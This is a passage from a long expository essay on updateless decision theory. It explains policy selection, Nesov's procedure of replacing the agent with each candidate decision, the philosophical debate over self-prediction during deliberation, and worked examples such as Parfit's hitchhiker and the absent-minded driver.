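But suppose a UDT1 agent treats its two answers as independent, and thinks there is only a 20% chance that it would say "$20" on the other side of the coin. Then asking for $20 is worth 0.2 × 20 = $4, and asking for $10 is worth 0.8 × 10 = $8, so it asks for $10. If it reasons the same way on the other side, it asks for $10 there too, as it expected. A UDT1.1 agent compares the policies directly and chooses to ask for $20 on both sides.

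Dai claimed only that UDT1.1 coordinates an agent with itself. Two different programs playing the copying game could break the tie between the best policies differently. The one that receives 1 might pick "A on 1, B on 2", while the one that receives 2 picks "B on 1, A on 2". Each has chosen a best policy, but both return A and earn nothing. Dai took this as a bad sign for the harder problem of getting agents with different preferences to reach a fair outcome.

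### Whether UDT1 needed fixing

McAllister replied that UDT1 could win the copying game with a suitable *M*, and he gave an example. When a copy receives input 1, this *M* assigns probability 1 to the other copy returning B, and when it receives input 2, *M* assigns probability 1 to the other copy returning A.

| Input | Output considered | Predicted outputs on 1 and 2 | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
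| 1 | A | A, B | $20 |
| 1 | B | B, B | $0 |
| 2 | A | A, A | $0 |
| 2 | B | A, B | $20 |

So the agent returns A on 1 and B on 2, and *M* turns out to be right. McAllister added that *M*'s other predictions are also sensible. If somebody tampered with the first copy and made it return B, the second would still return B, as *M* predicts.

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had decided which outputs the agent should choose and then built them into *M*. This method can make an agent choose anything, including the worst option available. Nesov thought of *M* as a general way of reasoning about programs, which somebody has to specify before knowing what game the agent will play.

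McAllister then tried to reach a winning *M* without assuming the answer. He required *M* to be certain, to be correct about the utility the agent would actually get, and to be correct about what would happen if somebody changed only one copy's output. He checked every case and found that only two versions of *M* meet these requirements. With one, the agent outputs A on input 1 and B on input 2. With the other, it outputs B on 1 and A on 2. Both win.

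This answer is better than it may look, because none of the three requirements refers to winning. But Nesov asked which of the two versions the agent would have. Nothing in the game favours either, so a reasoner would have no grounds for being certain of one. McAllister agreed that the agent's builder would need another rule to choose between them, and he doubted that his requirements would apply to other games.

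Nesov thought UDT1 might still work, because the inputs 1 and 2 are different and a good *M* might have some small basis for predicting A on one and B on the other. Dai couldn't see what in the algorithm would produce the difference.

The advantage of UDT1.1 is that it requires much less of *M*. When a UDT1 agent considers returning A on input 1, *M* has to predict the output on input 2. A UDT1.1 agent considers whole policies, which already specify both outputs, so *M* only has to calculate that different answers earn $10 each. Neither version explains what it means to suppose that the agent follows a policy it won't follow, but in UDT1.1 that is the only supposition left to explain.

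### A policy as one decision

Nesov described the same idea in terms of types in the 2018 exchange with Leong. Programmers sort values into types, such as numbers and text, and functions have types too. A function that takes an observation and returns an action has the type "observation → action". Nesov suggested making the agent's decision a function of this type. The agent then makes one decision, and any interaction with the world happens to that decision rather than to the agent.

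The copying game becomes:

```
def world():
    f = agent()
    return 20 if f(1) != f(2) else 0
```

Here `agent()` takes no input. It runs once and returns a policy `f`, which the world then applies to 1 and to 2. This is a bit like leaving written instructions with a solicitor, who looks up what to do as events unfold, after the writer has finished deciding.

Counterfactual mugging works the same way. The output of `f` on "heads" determines whether the AI pays in the heads world, and Omega computes the same output in the tails world to predict whether the AI would have paid. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver applies `f` to "town" to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, and a never-payer no longer has a separate decision to make in town.

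In 2010 Nesov doubted that a single function could represent a long interaction, in which the agent's output affects what it observes next. Dai answered that an input contains the agent's whole memory as well as its latest observation. A policy for chess, for example, gives a move for every possible record of the game so far. Nesov agreed that this works.

An agent that chooses a policy also has no opportunity to update, because it decides without an input and so has no observation to update on. Similarly, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) notes that being updateless makes no difference in normal-form games, where each player makes a single choice that doesn't depend on any observation. Being updateless matters only if the agent has to choose how to respond to something it observes.

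Comparing policies is not enough if the agent still conditions on what it has seen. In counterfactual mugging, an AI could update on "heads" and then compare the policy of paying with the policy of refusing. It would then consider only the world where the coin landed heads. Paying leaves it with 0 in that world and refusing leaves it with 100, so it would refuse, just as it would if it had compared actions.

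The difference is large in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the main box. An agent that would take only the main box in that case, and would take the $1,000 if the main box were empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both can expect $11,000. Yet an agent that conditions on seeing the $1,000,000 finds that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

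### Strategies in game theory

Game theorists have long treated a strategy as a complete plan, with a move for every position in which the player might have to act. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) explains UDT almost entirely in these terms. In this account, a player following UDT chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated before taking into account which position the player has reached.

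AlephNeil draws each problem as a tree for a game with one player. At some points the player chooses a move, and at others chance determines what happens. If the tree contains only these two kinds of points and the player never forgets anything, planning ahead and deciding on the spot don't conflict. The player can find the best overall strategy by working backwards from the final moves, updating at each point.

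AlephNeil represents predictors by adding points at which a "telepathic robot" moves. The robot has no goals, and its move depends on what the player would do in some position, even if the player never gets there. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is one such robot, so paying is the best strategy at the start, even though refusing looks better once the player is in town.

AlephNeil then replaces the robot with the player. If Omega's prediction always matches what the player would do on heads, the player can make both moves, provided it can't tell which one it is making. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a simpler game. Somebody tosses a coin out of sight, and the player may press a button. Pressing it loses $100 on heads and wins $10,000 on tails, so it is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 on average. This equals the difference between 5,050 and 100 in Dai's version.

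Almost everyone would press the button, but fewer would pay Omega. The obvious reason is that the button-presser doesn't know how the coin landed. AlephNeil's case for treating the games as equivalent depends on some philosophical assumptions, including that a person doesn't differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. Soares and Fallenstein make a weaker claim about a similar problem, that the agent in a sense acts as if it can't tell whether it is really observing something or is only part of somebody's prediction.

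In their blackmail problem, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy AI at least $150 million, unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the AI less than refusing, but an AI whose policy is to refuse never receives the demand.

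Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. Updating on every observation is itself a policy, so an agent that compares policies can always behave like one that updates, but the reverse isn't always possible. The agent that compares policies therefore never does worse, if we measure success by expected utility at the outset. They trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for making decisions by choosing a global policy, and mention a similar procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010.

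Most game theorists don't accept every strategy that looks good in advance. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 if he steals and another 50 if she takes revenge. Bob always steals from people who don't take revenge, but steals from vengeful people only 1% of the time. Alice's expected loss is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 if she is vengeful and 10 if she is forgiving.

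Vengeance and honesty can form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Standard game theory, unlike UDT, also requires subgame perfection, which means that a strategy must remain the best one from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. It therefore rejects Alice's strategy, because she would gain nothing by carrying out her threat after a theft.

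Choosing a complete strategy is easy with two inputs and two outputs. With 20-bit inputs, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs, and therefore 2 to the power of 1,048,576 policies. McAllister noticed that if inputs can be any length, there are infinitely many policies and a brute-force search never finishes. Nesov replied that an infinite set of options always has a finite description, which an agent can reason about without checking the options one by one. That may well be true, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the best policy.

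*Embedded Agency* raises the related difficulty that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A reader of AlephNeil's post suggested that the agent needn't have planned for everything, as long as it commits to acting as though it had. If Omega turns up unexpectedly, the agent can then work out which policy would have been best to adopt in advance. Dai's algorithm also allows this, since it can calculate after the input arrives. But it still uses the world programs and probabilities it started with, and if none of those programs contains anything like Omega, it has no basis for deciding whether to pay.

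## Treating the decision as unknown while describing the situation

An agent that compares policies will follow only one of them, and its code already determines which. Nesov's procedure starts by describing the situation without assuming which policy the agent will follow. This is possible because the agent's code can determine its choice without the agent knowing what that choice is.

### Fixed by the code but unknown to the agent

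A chess program's code determines its next move before the search starts, but the program has to search to find that move.

*Controlling Constant Programs* makes the same point about `world()`, the program for Newcomb's problem. The program's code determines its output, but the agent knows only some true statements and can derive only some of the others, so it may not be able to work out the output.

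Nesov singles out statements about the agent's own decision, such as "`agent()` returns one box". The agent usually can't infer whether this statement is true, but can make it true by taking one box. By studying `world()`, the agent can work out the result of each choice without knowing which it will make. When it takes one box, it learns that `world()` returns 1,000,000.

Treating one's decision as unknown differs from waiting for a medical test result, which doesn't depend on what the patient decides. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, draws a similar contrast between someone who falls out of a helicopter and a hiker who reaches a junction. The person who falls will hit the ground whatever she wants, while the hiker's turn depends on her beliefs and desires and how she puts them together. Schwarz says the hiker can turn left if some variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to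 a decision that takes her left. She can have this kind of control even if her actual beliefs and desires make it certain that she will turn right.

Nesov's "usually" allows for exceptions. An agent can't forecast its decision by just running its own code, because that code includes the attempt to forecast, so the run would never finish. A cleverer proof might succeed, but an agent that proves what it will do can then prove any claim about what would happen if it chose another option.

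Other people may still be able to predict the agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's act, even with full information about the agent and its circumstances, and even if the agent doesn't decide at random. Nesov doesn't need that claim. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker may know what the hitchhiker will do while she is still deciding.

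### Leong's first reading and Nesov's correction

In their 2018 exchange, Leong first thought Nesov was listing every situation the agent might experience or be simulated in, with a decision already attached to each. On that reading, one would then group the decisions that must agree and pick the group with the best outcome.

For the hitchhiker, the list has a simulated decision, which the driver uses as his forecast, and an actual decision in town. That makes four combinations:

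| Simulated decision | Actual decision | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | −50 | None |
| Pay | Refuse | 0 | The driver is wrong |
| Refuse | Pay | −1,000,000 | The driver is wrong, and she never reaches town |
| Refuse | Refuse | −1,000,000 | She never reaches town |

The highest-scoring combination is impossible, so the method works only if it excludes that row before choosing the best one. Grouping the linked decisions leaves only the first and last rows. Ten linked decisions instead of two would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and grouping would have to remove 1,022 of them.

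Even then, the last row describes a hitchhiker who refuses in town and never gets there. Leong agreed that this method gives the right answer, but asked what about such a hitchhiker makes the driver leave her behind. It can't be anything she does in town, since she never arrives. A causal theorist could alter the model to put her in town, but the altered situation is impossible, and her decision in it may have no connection with her decisions in possible situations.

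Nesov replied that he wasn't attaching decisions to situations at all. "Situations are not evaluated", he wrote. They contain instances of the agent, and at this stage nobody knows what those instances will decide, even if the situation determines it. As a program, the hitchhiker's situation looks like this:

```
def world():
    if hitchhiker("town") == "pay":
        return -50 if hitchhiker("town") == "pay" else 0
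    return -1000000
```

The first call to `hitchhiker` is the driver's forecast, and the second is the hitchhiker's response on arrival. Anybody can find both calls without knowing what `hitchhiker` returns. The program contains no claim that she is in town or that she refuses, so there is no contradiction. Nesov first finds the calls, then replaces them with a candidate decision.

The order matters because a decision written into the description becomes one of the facts. Suppose the hitchhiker's code makes her pay. A description that includes her code and also says "she refuses" is contradictory even before anyone considers what refusing would lead to. Leaving her decision open avoids this contradiction. Similarly, someone can write down the equation *x* + 3 = 10 and rearrange it without using the fact that *x* is 7, even though the equation determines *x*.

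The first call also answers Leong's question about what the driver detects, which is the hitchhiker's response to the input "town".

### The case against predicting your own choice

Some philosophers make the much stronger claim that an agent deciding what to do shouldn't assign any probability to the actions it is choosing between, a view usually summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction." If they are right, an agent following Nesov's procedure must not have any forecast of its decision, even one it leaves out of its description of the situation.

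Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, an agent can't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, she can't give them probabilities at all.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, defends the strong version for models of decision making. His main argument is as follows:

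1. An agent chooses the act she likes most.
2. How much she likes an act depends on what she thinks will result from it and how much she likes those results.
3. The probability that she will perform the act therefore plays no part in her choice, and nobody could work it out from her choices or preferences.
4. A decision model should contain only the probabilities and utilities that show up in choices and preferences.
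5. So it should not contain probabilities for acts.

The student deciding whether to study for an exam illustrates the third step, because the values of her two options didn't depend on the probability that she would study.

Spohn also argues from betting. An agent's probability for rain shows up in the odds at which she will bet on it, but her willingness to bet on her own act depends on the gain, not the odds. In an example from Rabinowicz, an agent would need to gain more than 4 to prefer act *A* to act *B*. She will accept a bet on *A* that costs 10 and pays 15, because she can do *A* and gain 5. But she will turn down a bet at the same odds that costs 4 and pays 6, because she would gain only 2.

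If a deliberating agent can't assign probabilities to her own acts, as Spohn holds, she also can't assign overall probabilities to anything that depends on them. Suppose a student passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.5 if she doesn't. If she thinks her overall chance of passing is 0.7, her probability of studying must be (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. So Spohn has to say that she has no overall probability of passing either, at least while she is deciding.

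Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, starts from the weak thesis and argues for the strong one. With a prize of 10 to make it concrete, the argument runs:

1. An act is available to an agent only if she hasn't ruled out doing it.
2. Suppose she has probabilities for her options, and these are the odds at which she would bet on them.
3. She prefers *a* to *b*, and somebody offers her a bet that pays 10 if she does *a*. She can take the bet and do *a*, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 10.
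4. Paying 10 for a prize of 10 means she is certain that she will do *a*.
5. She has therefore ruled out *b*, so *b* is not available.
6. The same reasoning removes every act that rational choice would reject, which leaves the principles of rational choice nothing to reject.

Levi concludes that we should give up the supposition in line 2. He complains that an agent's probabilities for her options would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, but his conclusion doesn't make it incoherent for her to have them.

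Levi concludes from the thesis that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that, given either prediction, the agent will probably choose as predicted. To compare her options, she needs the reverse, the probability of each prediction given her choice, and calculating it requires a prior probability for the prediction. If she is 99% likely to choose as predicted under either prediction, and thinks the two predictions equally likely, one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the predictor expected it. If she instead gives the one-boxing prediction a prior probability of 1%, one-boxing makes it only 50% likely. But a prior probability for the prediction fixes a probability for her own choice, which Levi doesn't allow.

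This objection doesn't apply if we specify the predictor's accuracy for each choice from the start, as when the predictor correctly identifies 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have probabilities for consequences given her acts without having any for the acts themselves. The objection also doesn't apply to world programs like Slepnev's, because they calculate the prediction from the agent's code.

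### Replies from those who allow self-prediction

Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that the agent would accept doing *a* and betting that she will as a package. She might not want the bet by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but if she has any doubt about whether she will swerve, she should not accelerate. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts of the package, so she has no room for doubt. Considering the bet by itself would mean considering someone who isn't deciding whether to do *a*.

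Levi's answer seems fair, but it weakens the link between bets and beliefs that the argument needs. If the agent can win the bet by doing *a*, the price she will pay shows that she prefers *a*, not how likely she thought she was to do it before the offer. Levi accepts that the argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects that equation because a bet can change the probability it is supposed to measure. He is highly confident of falling asleep on any given night, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it.

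Hájek also questions whether choosing rationally implies knowing what one will choose. An agent may be sure that she will pick the best option without knowing which option that is, which is why she is deliberating. She can also be certain that she won't choose an option and still be able to choose it, just as a diner who has settled on red wine can still order white.

The philosopher Huw Price also argues for the thesis on the grounds that, from her own perspective, an agent has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek answers that she usually has more evidence than anybody else, because she knows how she chose before and can notice that she is leaning towards the red. Hájek draws on the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that an agent's own volition is evidence that overrides what onlookers know about her.

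Hájek disputes Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no use by citing Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation. In these models, the agent starts with a probability for each option and uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities. She then raises the probability of any option that does better than her current mixture, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing. The models answer the claim that no decision theory uses such probabilities, but Spohn could still prefer a theory that doesn't.

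Hájek finds the wider ban hard to believe too. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't say how likely she is to worry until he has decided.

Part of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the strong thesis holds in one model of belief but fails in a trivial extension of it. The model follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey in defining degrees of belief by how they are measured. On this account, Joyce's rejection of the thesis depends on what he means by terms such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

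### What Nesov's step needs

Nesov's procedure requires only that nobody use the decision as a premise while describing the situation. An agent may have a belief about what she will do, as long as she leaves it out of the description, so the procedure doesn't need even the weak thesis.

Suppose the hitchhiker thinks there is a 90% chance that she will pay. With a perfect driver, she should expect a score of

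0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−1,000,000) = −100,045.

This is a reasonable forecast of how her day will go, but it isn't the value of either option. Paying is worth −50 and refusing is worth −1,000,000, whether her probability of paying is 90% or 10%. Spohn could point out that her forecast didn't affect the comparison, and Hájek could point out that she had one anyway. Nesov's step is compatible with both points.

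Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, states the thesis as the view that it isn't rational to take predictions of one's own choice into account when deliberating, which is closer to Nesov's requirement. An agent that does use such predictions can go wrong, as the UDT1 agent did when it asked for $10 because it expected to give the same answer if the coin had landed the other way.

Banning all use of self-prediction would go too far, as *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues. Someone who knows she will finish any packet of biscuits she opens has a good reason not to open one. Whether Nesov's step lets her use this knowledge depends on what she is deciding. If her policy covers how many biscuits she eats, she should treat that as unknown too. If she really can't stop once she has started, her later eating is a fact about the world and belongs in the description of the situation.

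Unlike UDT, Levi allows an agent to predict her later choices, because they are not yet options for her. He therefore denies that choosing a complete strategy in advance is equivalent to choosing at each stage. A UDT1.1 agent chooses its responses to every input in a single decision, so it treats all of those responses as unknown from the start.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take the opposite approach and design agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent assigns probabilities to many possible "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings. From these probabilities it derives a self-model, which gives the probability of its next action, and an environment model, which gives the probability of its next observation after that action.

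The self-model can't make the choice, because it only says what the agent expects to do. To evaluate a policy π, the agent replaces the self-model with π and keeps the environment model. If *h* stands for everything that has happened so far, *a* for the next action and *e* for the next observation, each step has probability

π(*a* | *h*) × ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*),

where ρ is the agent's combined belief about all the universes. The forecast of its own action, ρ(*a* | *h*), has dropped out. So even an agent built around self-prediction doesn't weight its options by how likely it is to take them.

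But in the environment model, the action is still evidence about which universe the agent is in. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with a similar agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.1 in the other.

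If the agent cooperates, it is probably in the first universe, and the chance that the other player cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that chance is 0.18.

- Cooperating: 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 0 = 2.46
- Defecting: 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.72

So it cooperates. An agent that ignored the evidence from its own action would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 0.5 whichever action it took. It would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it would defect.

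According to Meulemans and colleagues, the main advantage of the design is that an agent that models itself can use what it knows about its own behaviour to predict similar agents, and can cooperate with them without reading their code. They also show that a preference for simple explanations leads agents to expect such similarities, because a universe whose inhabitants resemble each other takes less code to describe.

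If the agent becomes certain that it won't take some action, the environment model has the same problem that evidential decision theory has with acts of probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent assigns every possible history a nonzero probability. They note that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

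Treating the decision as unknown makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it and an identical twin always cooperate, and the only other universe it considers is a random one, where the twin cooperates half the time. If it imagines defecting, it concludes that it must be in the random universe. Defecting then seems to be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, the same as cooperating with a reliable twin. In fact the twin would defect too, and both would get 1. An agent that considered more universes might do better, but its estimate would depend on the probability it had assigned to universes in which both defect.

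An agent that predicts its own actions must also include itself in its beliefs about the universe. Its predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if it gives some probability to the true universe, but that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on those same beliefs. Joint AIXI is a related design that plans using predictions of its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues report that its behaviour is too complex for any of the universes it considers, and that it fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences. They solve the problem for their own agents with an idealised predictor that can reason consistently about programs that use it.

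Even a successful agent of this kind is not updateless, because it looks for the best policy given everything it has observed so far. In counterfactual mugging, it would therefore keep the $100 after seeing heads. Meulemans and colleagues mention functional decision theory and a version of evidential theory that evaluates whole policies, but set both aside, partly because they are hard to formalise for agents that act over many steps.

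## Removing the agent and filling the gaps with each option

After describing the situation with the decision left open, one removes the agent and tries each option in the gaps. Nesov explained this to Leong using the lambda calculus, a notation in which a program is an expression that one rewrites step by step until nothing is left to calculate.

### The steps

A term is any expression that a computer can evaluate, from 2 + 3 to a large program. The procedure goes as follows:

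1. Write the situation as a term *W*, which contains the agent's own term *A* in one or more places.
2. Replace every instance of *A* with a variable *x*. The result is *D*(*x*), the situation with holes, which Nesov also calls a dependence.
3. Put *A* back into the gaps and check that *D*(*A*) is equivalent to *W*.
4. For each candidate decision *a*, put *a* into the gaps and calculate *D*(*a*).
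5. Choose the *a* with the best result.

Every gap gets the same *a*, because every instance carries out the same decision. If the agent chooses a policy, the whole policy goes into each gap.

In Newcomb's problem, *W* is Slepnev's program `world()` and *A* is `agent()`. Replacing both calls gives:

```
def D(x):
    opaque = 0 if x == "both" else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if x == "both" else 0
    return opaque + extra
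```

*D*("one") is 1,000,000 + 0 = 1,000,000, and *D*("both") is 0 + 1,000 = 1,000. The agent takes one box.

In the third step, two terms are "equivalent" if they evaluate to the same result, as 2 + 3 and 5 do, even if they are written differently. For example, a predictor might run code quite unlike the agent's that always gives the agent's answer. *D*(*A*) then has the agent's code where *W* had the predictor's.

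The check catches some mistakes, such as accidentally doubling the prize while rewriting the program, but not a failure to remove every instance of the agent. If *x* replaces only the second call to `agent()`, putting `agent()` back restores `world()` exactly, so the check succeeds. Finding every instance is a separate, harder problem.

Drahflow, a reader of *Controlling Constant Programs*, proposed almost the same procedure in 2010. He suggested going through the possible actions, running the world's code with each one in place of the call to the agent, and returning the action with the highest payoff. Nesov replied with a version of the program in which the predictor runs different code, so replacing the visible call does not replace the prediction. His reply addressed only which parts of the program to replace, not the substitution itself.

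Removing the agent also stops the calculation from going round in circles. An agent that tested its options by running `world()` would end up calling itself without end. `D` doesn't call `agent()`, so the agent can safely call `D`:

```
def agent():
    return max(["one", "both"], key=D)
```

This returns whichever option gives `D` its highest value.

### Why no contradiction arises

Arithmetic gives a simple example. Let *W* be (2 + 3) × 10 + (2 + 3), and let *A* be 2 + 3. Then *D*(*x*) is 10*x* + *x*. Putting 2 + 3 back gives 55, the value of *W*, and putting in 6 gives 66. We can work out that *D*(6) = 66 without supposing that 2 + 3 is 6, because *D* no longer contains 2 + 3.

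The same goes for an agent whose code makes it take one box. If we keep that code in the description and add that the agent takes both, the description is contradictory. *D*("both") is not, because it has "both" where the code used to be and nothing else in it implies that the agent takes one box.

It helps to compare two statements that look alike:

- *D*("both") gives 1,000.
- If `agent()` returns "both", then `world()` returns 1,000.

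The statement about *D* is true, and anyone can check it by running the code. The "if" statement is also true, but only in an empty way. In the logic mathematicians use for programs, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The agent takes one box, so it is just as true that if `agent()` returns "both", then `world()` returns a billion. *Controlling Constant Programs* acknowledges that such a statement gives no information about the world program's output. An agent can still reason with these statements if it can't tell which of them are empty, but that is a different method with its own problems.

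An agent should care about *D*("both"), even though it describes nothing that ever happens, because comparing the scores of all the options lets the agent get the highest one. By the check in the third step, if the agent returns *a*, then *D*(*a*) = *D*(*A*) = *W*, so the score it calculated for the option it takes is the score it actually gets. An agent that picks the option with the highest score therefore gets that score. An agent with different code, placed in the same gaps, would get the score listed for whatever option it returned.

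This defence works only if the list stays the same whatever the agent decides. Leaving an instance of the agent in the situation can make the list depend on the decision, as happens with the hitchhiker.

### Parfit's hitchhiker with two gaps and with one

Write *x* for the hitchhiker's response to the input "town". Replacing both calls in her program gives:

```
def D(x):
    if x == "pay":
        return -50 if x == "pay" else 0
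    return -1000000
```

The gap in the `if` line holds the driver's forecast, and the gap below it holds what she does on arrival.

- *D*("pay"): the driver forecasts payment, takes her to town, and she pays. The result is −50.
- *D*("refuse"): the driver forecasts refusal and leaves her in the desert. The result is −1,000,000.

The program still contains the 0 for someone who gets the lift and keeps her money. No value of *x* produces it, because *x* would have to be "pay" in one line and "refuse" in the next.

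Now suppose that she is someone who pays, and that we remove her only from the town. The forecast stays at "pay", and what remains is:

```
def D_town(x):
    return -50 if x == "pay" else 0
```

The score for refusing is now 0, which is higher than the score for paying. But a hitchhiker who acted on this result would refuse to pay. The driver would foresee this, and the hitchhiker would get −1,000,000.

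Had we started with a hitchhiker who refuses, the forecast would have stayed at "refuse" and the scores would have been different again:

| Left in the description | Score for paying | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of her decision | −50 | −1,000,000 |
| A forecast that she pays | −50 | 0 |
| A forecast that she refuses | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

If the description still includes a forecast, a hitchhiker who pays finds that she would do better to refuse, and one who refuses finds that it makes no difference, so neither has a reason to pay. The scores also depend on whether she pays, which is what she is trying to decide. When the description leaves her out entirely, every hitchhiker who does the calculation gets the scores in the top row.

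*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* also uses "world models with holes", but its model of the town has a hole only for her action and already lists the prediction as Pay, so filling the hole with not paying produces a contradiction. Leong avoided this contradiction by turning to inputs, while Nesov avoids it by leaving the prediction open too.

### How causal surgery differs

Causal decision theorists also remove part of a situation and put an alternative in its place, as Nesov remarked to Leong, but they remove a smaller part.

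*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the operation in a standard statistical form. Each variable has an equation for how its causes determine it, and surgery replaces the equation for the act with the chosen value. Anything that isn't causally downstream of the act stays the same.

This kind of surgery passes its own version of the third step, because setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else unchanged. Sjölander calls this condition consistency.

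Sjölander's main example is the smoking lesion, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Suppose that smoking itself is harmless, as in many versions, and that its pleasure is worth 10. Deleting the equation for smoking doesn't affect the lesion, so smoking is worth 10 more than not smoking, with or without the lesion. Nesov's procedure gives the same result, provided that the lesion merely inclines people to smoke and doesn't carry out their decision procedure. AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, also concludes that UDT would recommend smoking.

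In Newcomb's problem, the choice doesn't cause the prediction either, so surgery leaves the prediction fixed, like the lesion, and favours taking both boxes. Consistency holds here as well, because if we set a one-boxer's act to taking one box, she gets the $1,000,000 she was getting anyway. Both ways of cutting therefore pass the test, so we can't use it to decide which is right. That depends on whether the prediction is more like a gene or more like a second copy of the decision.

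In Slepnev's program it is plainly a copy, since both lines call the same code. This is much less obvious for a human predictor who relies on a questionnaire and a hunch.

### One decision at two intersections

One decision can fill several gaps even when nobody predicts the agent. For example, a driver is going home along a road with two intersections that look exactly alike. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an intersection, he can't remember whether he has already passed one. *Absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the link between his two decisions comes purely from his bad memory.

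With the driver removed, the situation is:

```
def D(x):
    if x == "exit":
        return 0
    if x == "exit":
        return 4
    return 1
```

*D*("exit") is 0 and *D*("continue") is 1. The driver can't get the 4 for the same reason the hitchhiker can't get the 0. The two programs have the same structure, in which the best outcome requires one option at the first gap and a different one at the second, but the same option has to fill both. AlephNeil described the driver's problem as equivalent to a probabilistic variant of the hitchhiker's.

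The driver can do better than 1 by leaving his choice to chance. Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* represents this with a world program that hands the agent a random string at each intersection. The policy is the same both times, but the strings can differ, so it may return "continue" at one intersection and "exit" at the other. If *p* is the probability of continuing, there are three ways the trip can go:

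- He exits at the first intersection, with probability 1 − *p*, and gets 0.
- He passes the first and exits at the second, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and gets 4.
- He passes both, with probability *p*², and gets 1.

So

*D*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. At that value, *D* = 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, the highest average he can achieve.

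The hitchhiker, in contrast, should always pay rather than gamble. Suppose the driver forecasts her choice with an independent draw from the same probabilities she uses. If she pays with probability *p*, her average score is −1,000,000(1 − *p*) − 50*p*². This score keeps rising until *p* = 1, because the 50 she might save by not paying is tiny compared with the 1,000,000 she loses if she is left in the desert.

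The *p*² in these formulas appears because the same number fills two gaps. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent that can return to the same decision without knowing it has an average payoff containing higher powers of the probability it chooses. In one example, the agent may face the decision three times. The payoff is 1 for continuing every time, 10 for continuing twice and then exiting, and 0 for exiting any earlier. The average payoff is *p*³ + 10*p*²(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of about 1.83 at *p* = 20/27, or about 0.74.

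Ordinary forgetfulness doesn't have this effect. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes a merely forgetful agent, which can't recall its earlier choice, from an absent-minded one, which can't recall whether it has chosen at all. The forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, so it can fill the gaps differently. The absent-minded agent uses a single rule for more than one decision, which the diagram shows with arrows from the rule to each of those decisions.

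### What goes wrong if the driver fills the gaps separately

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) review the argument among game theorists that followed their publication of the problem. Several of the replies they discuss treat the two intersections as separate decisions in some way.

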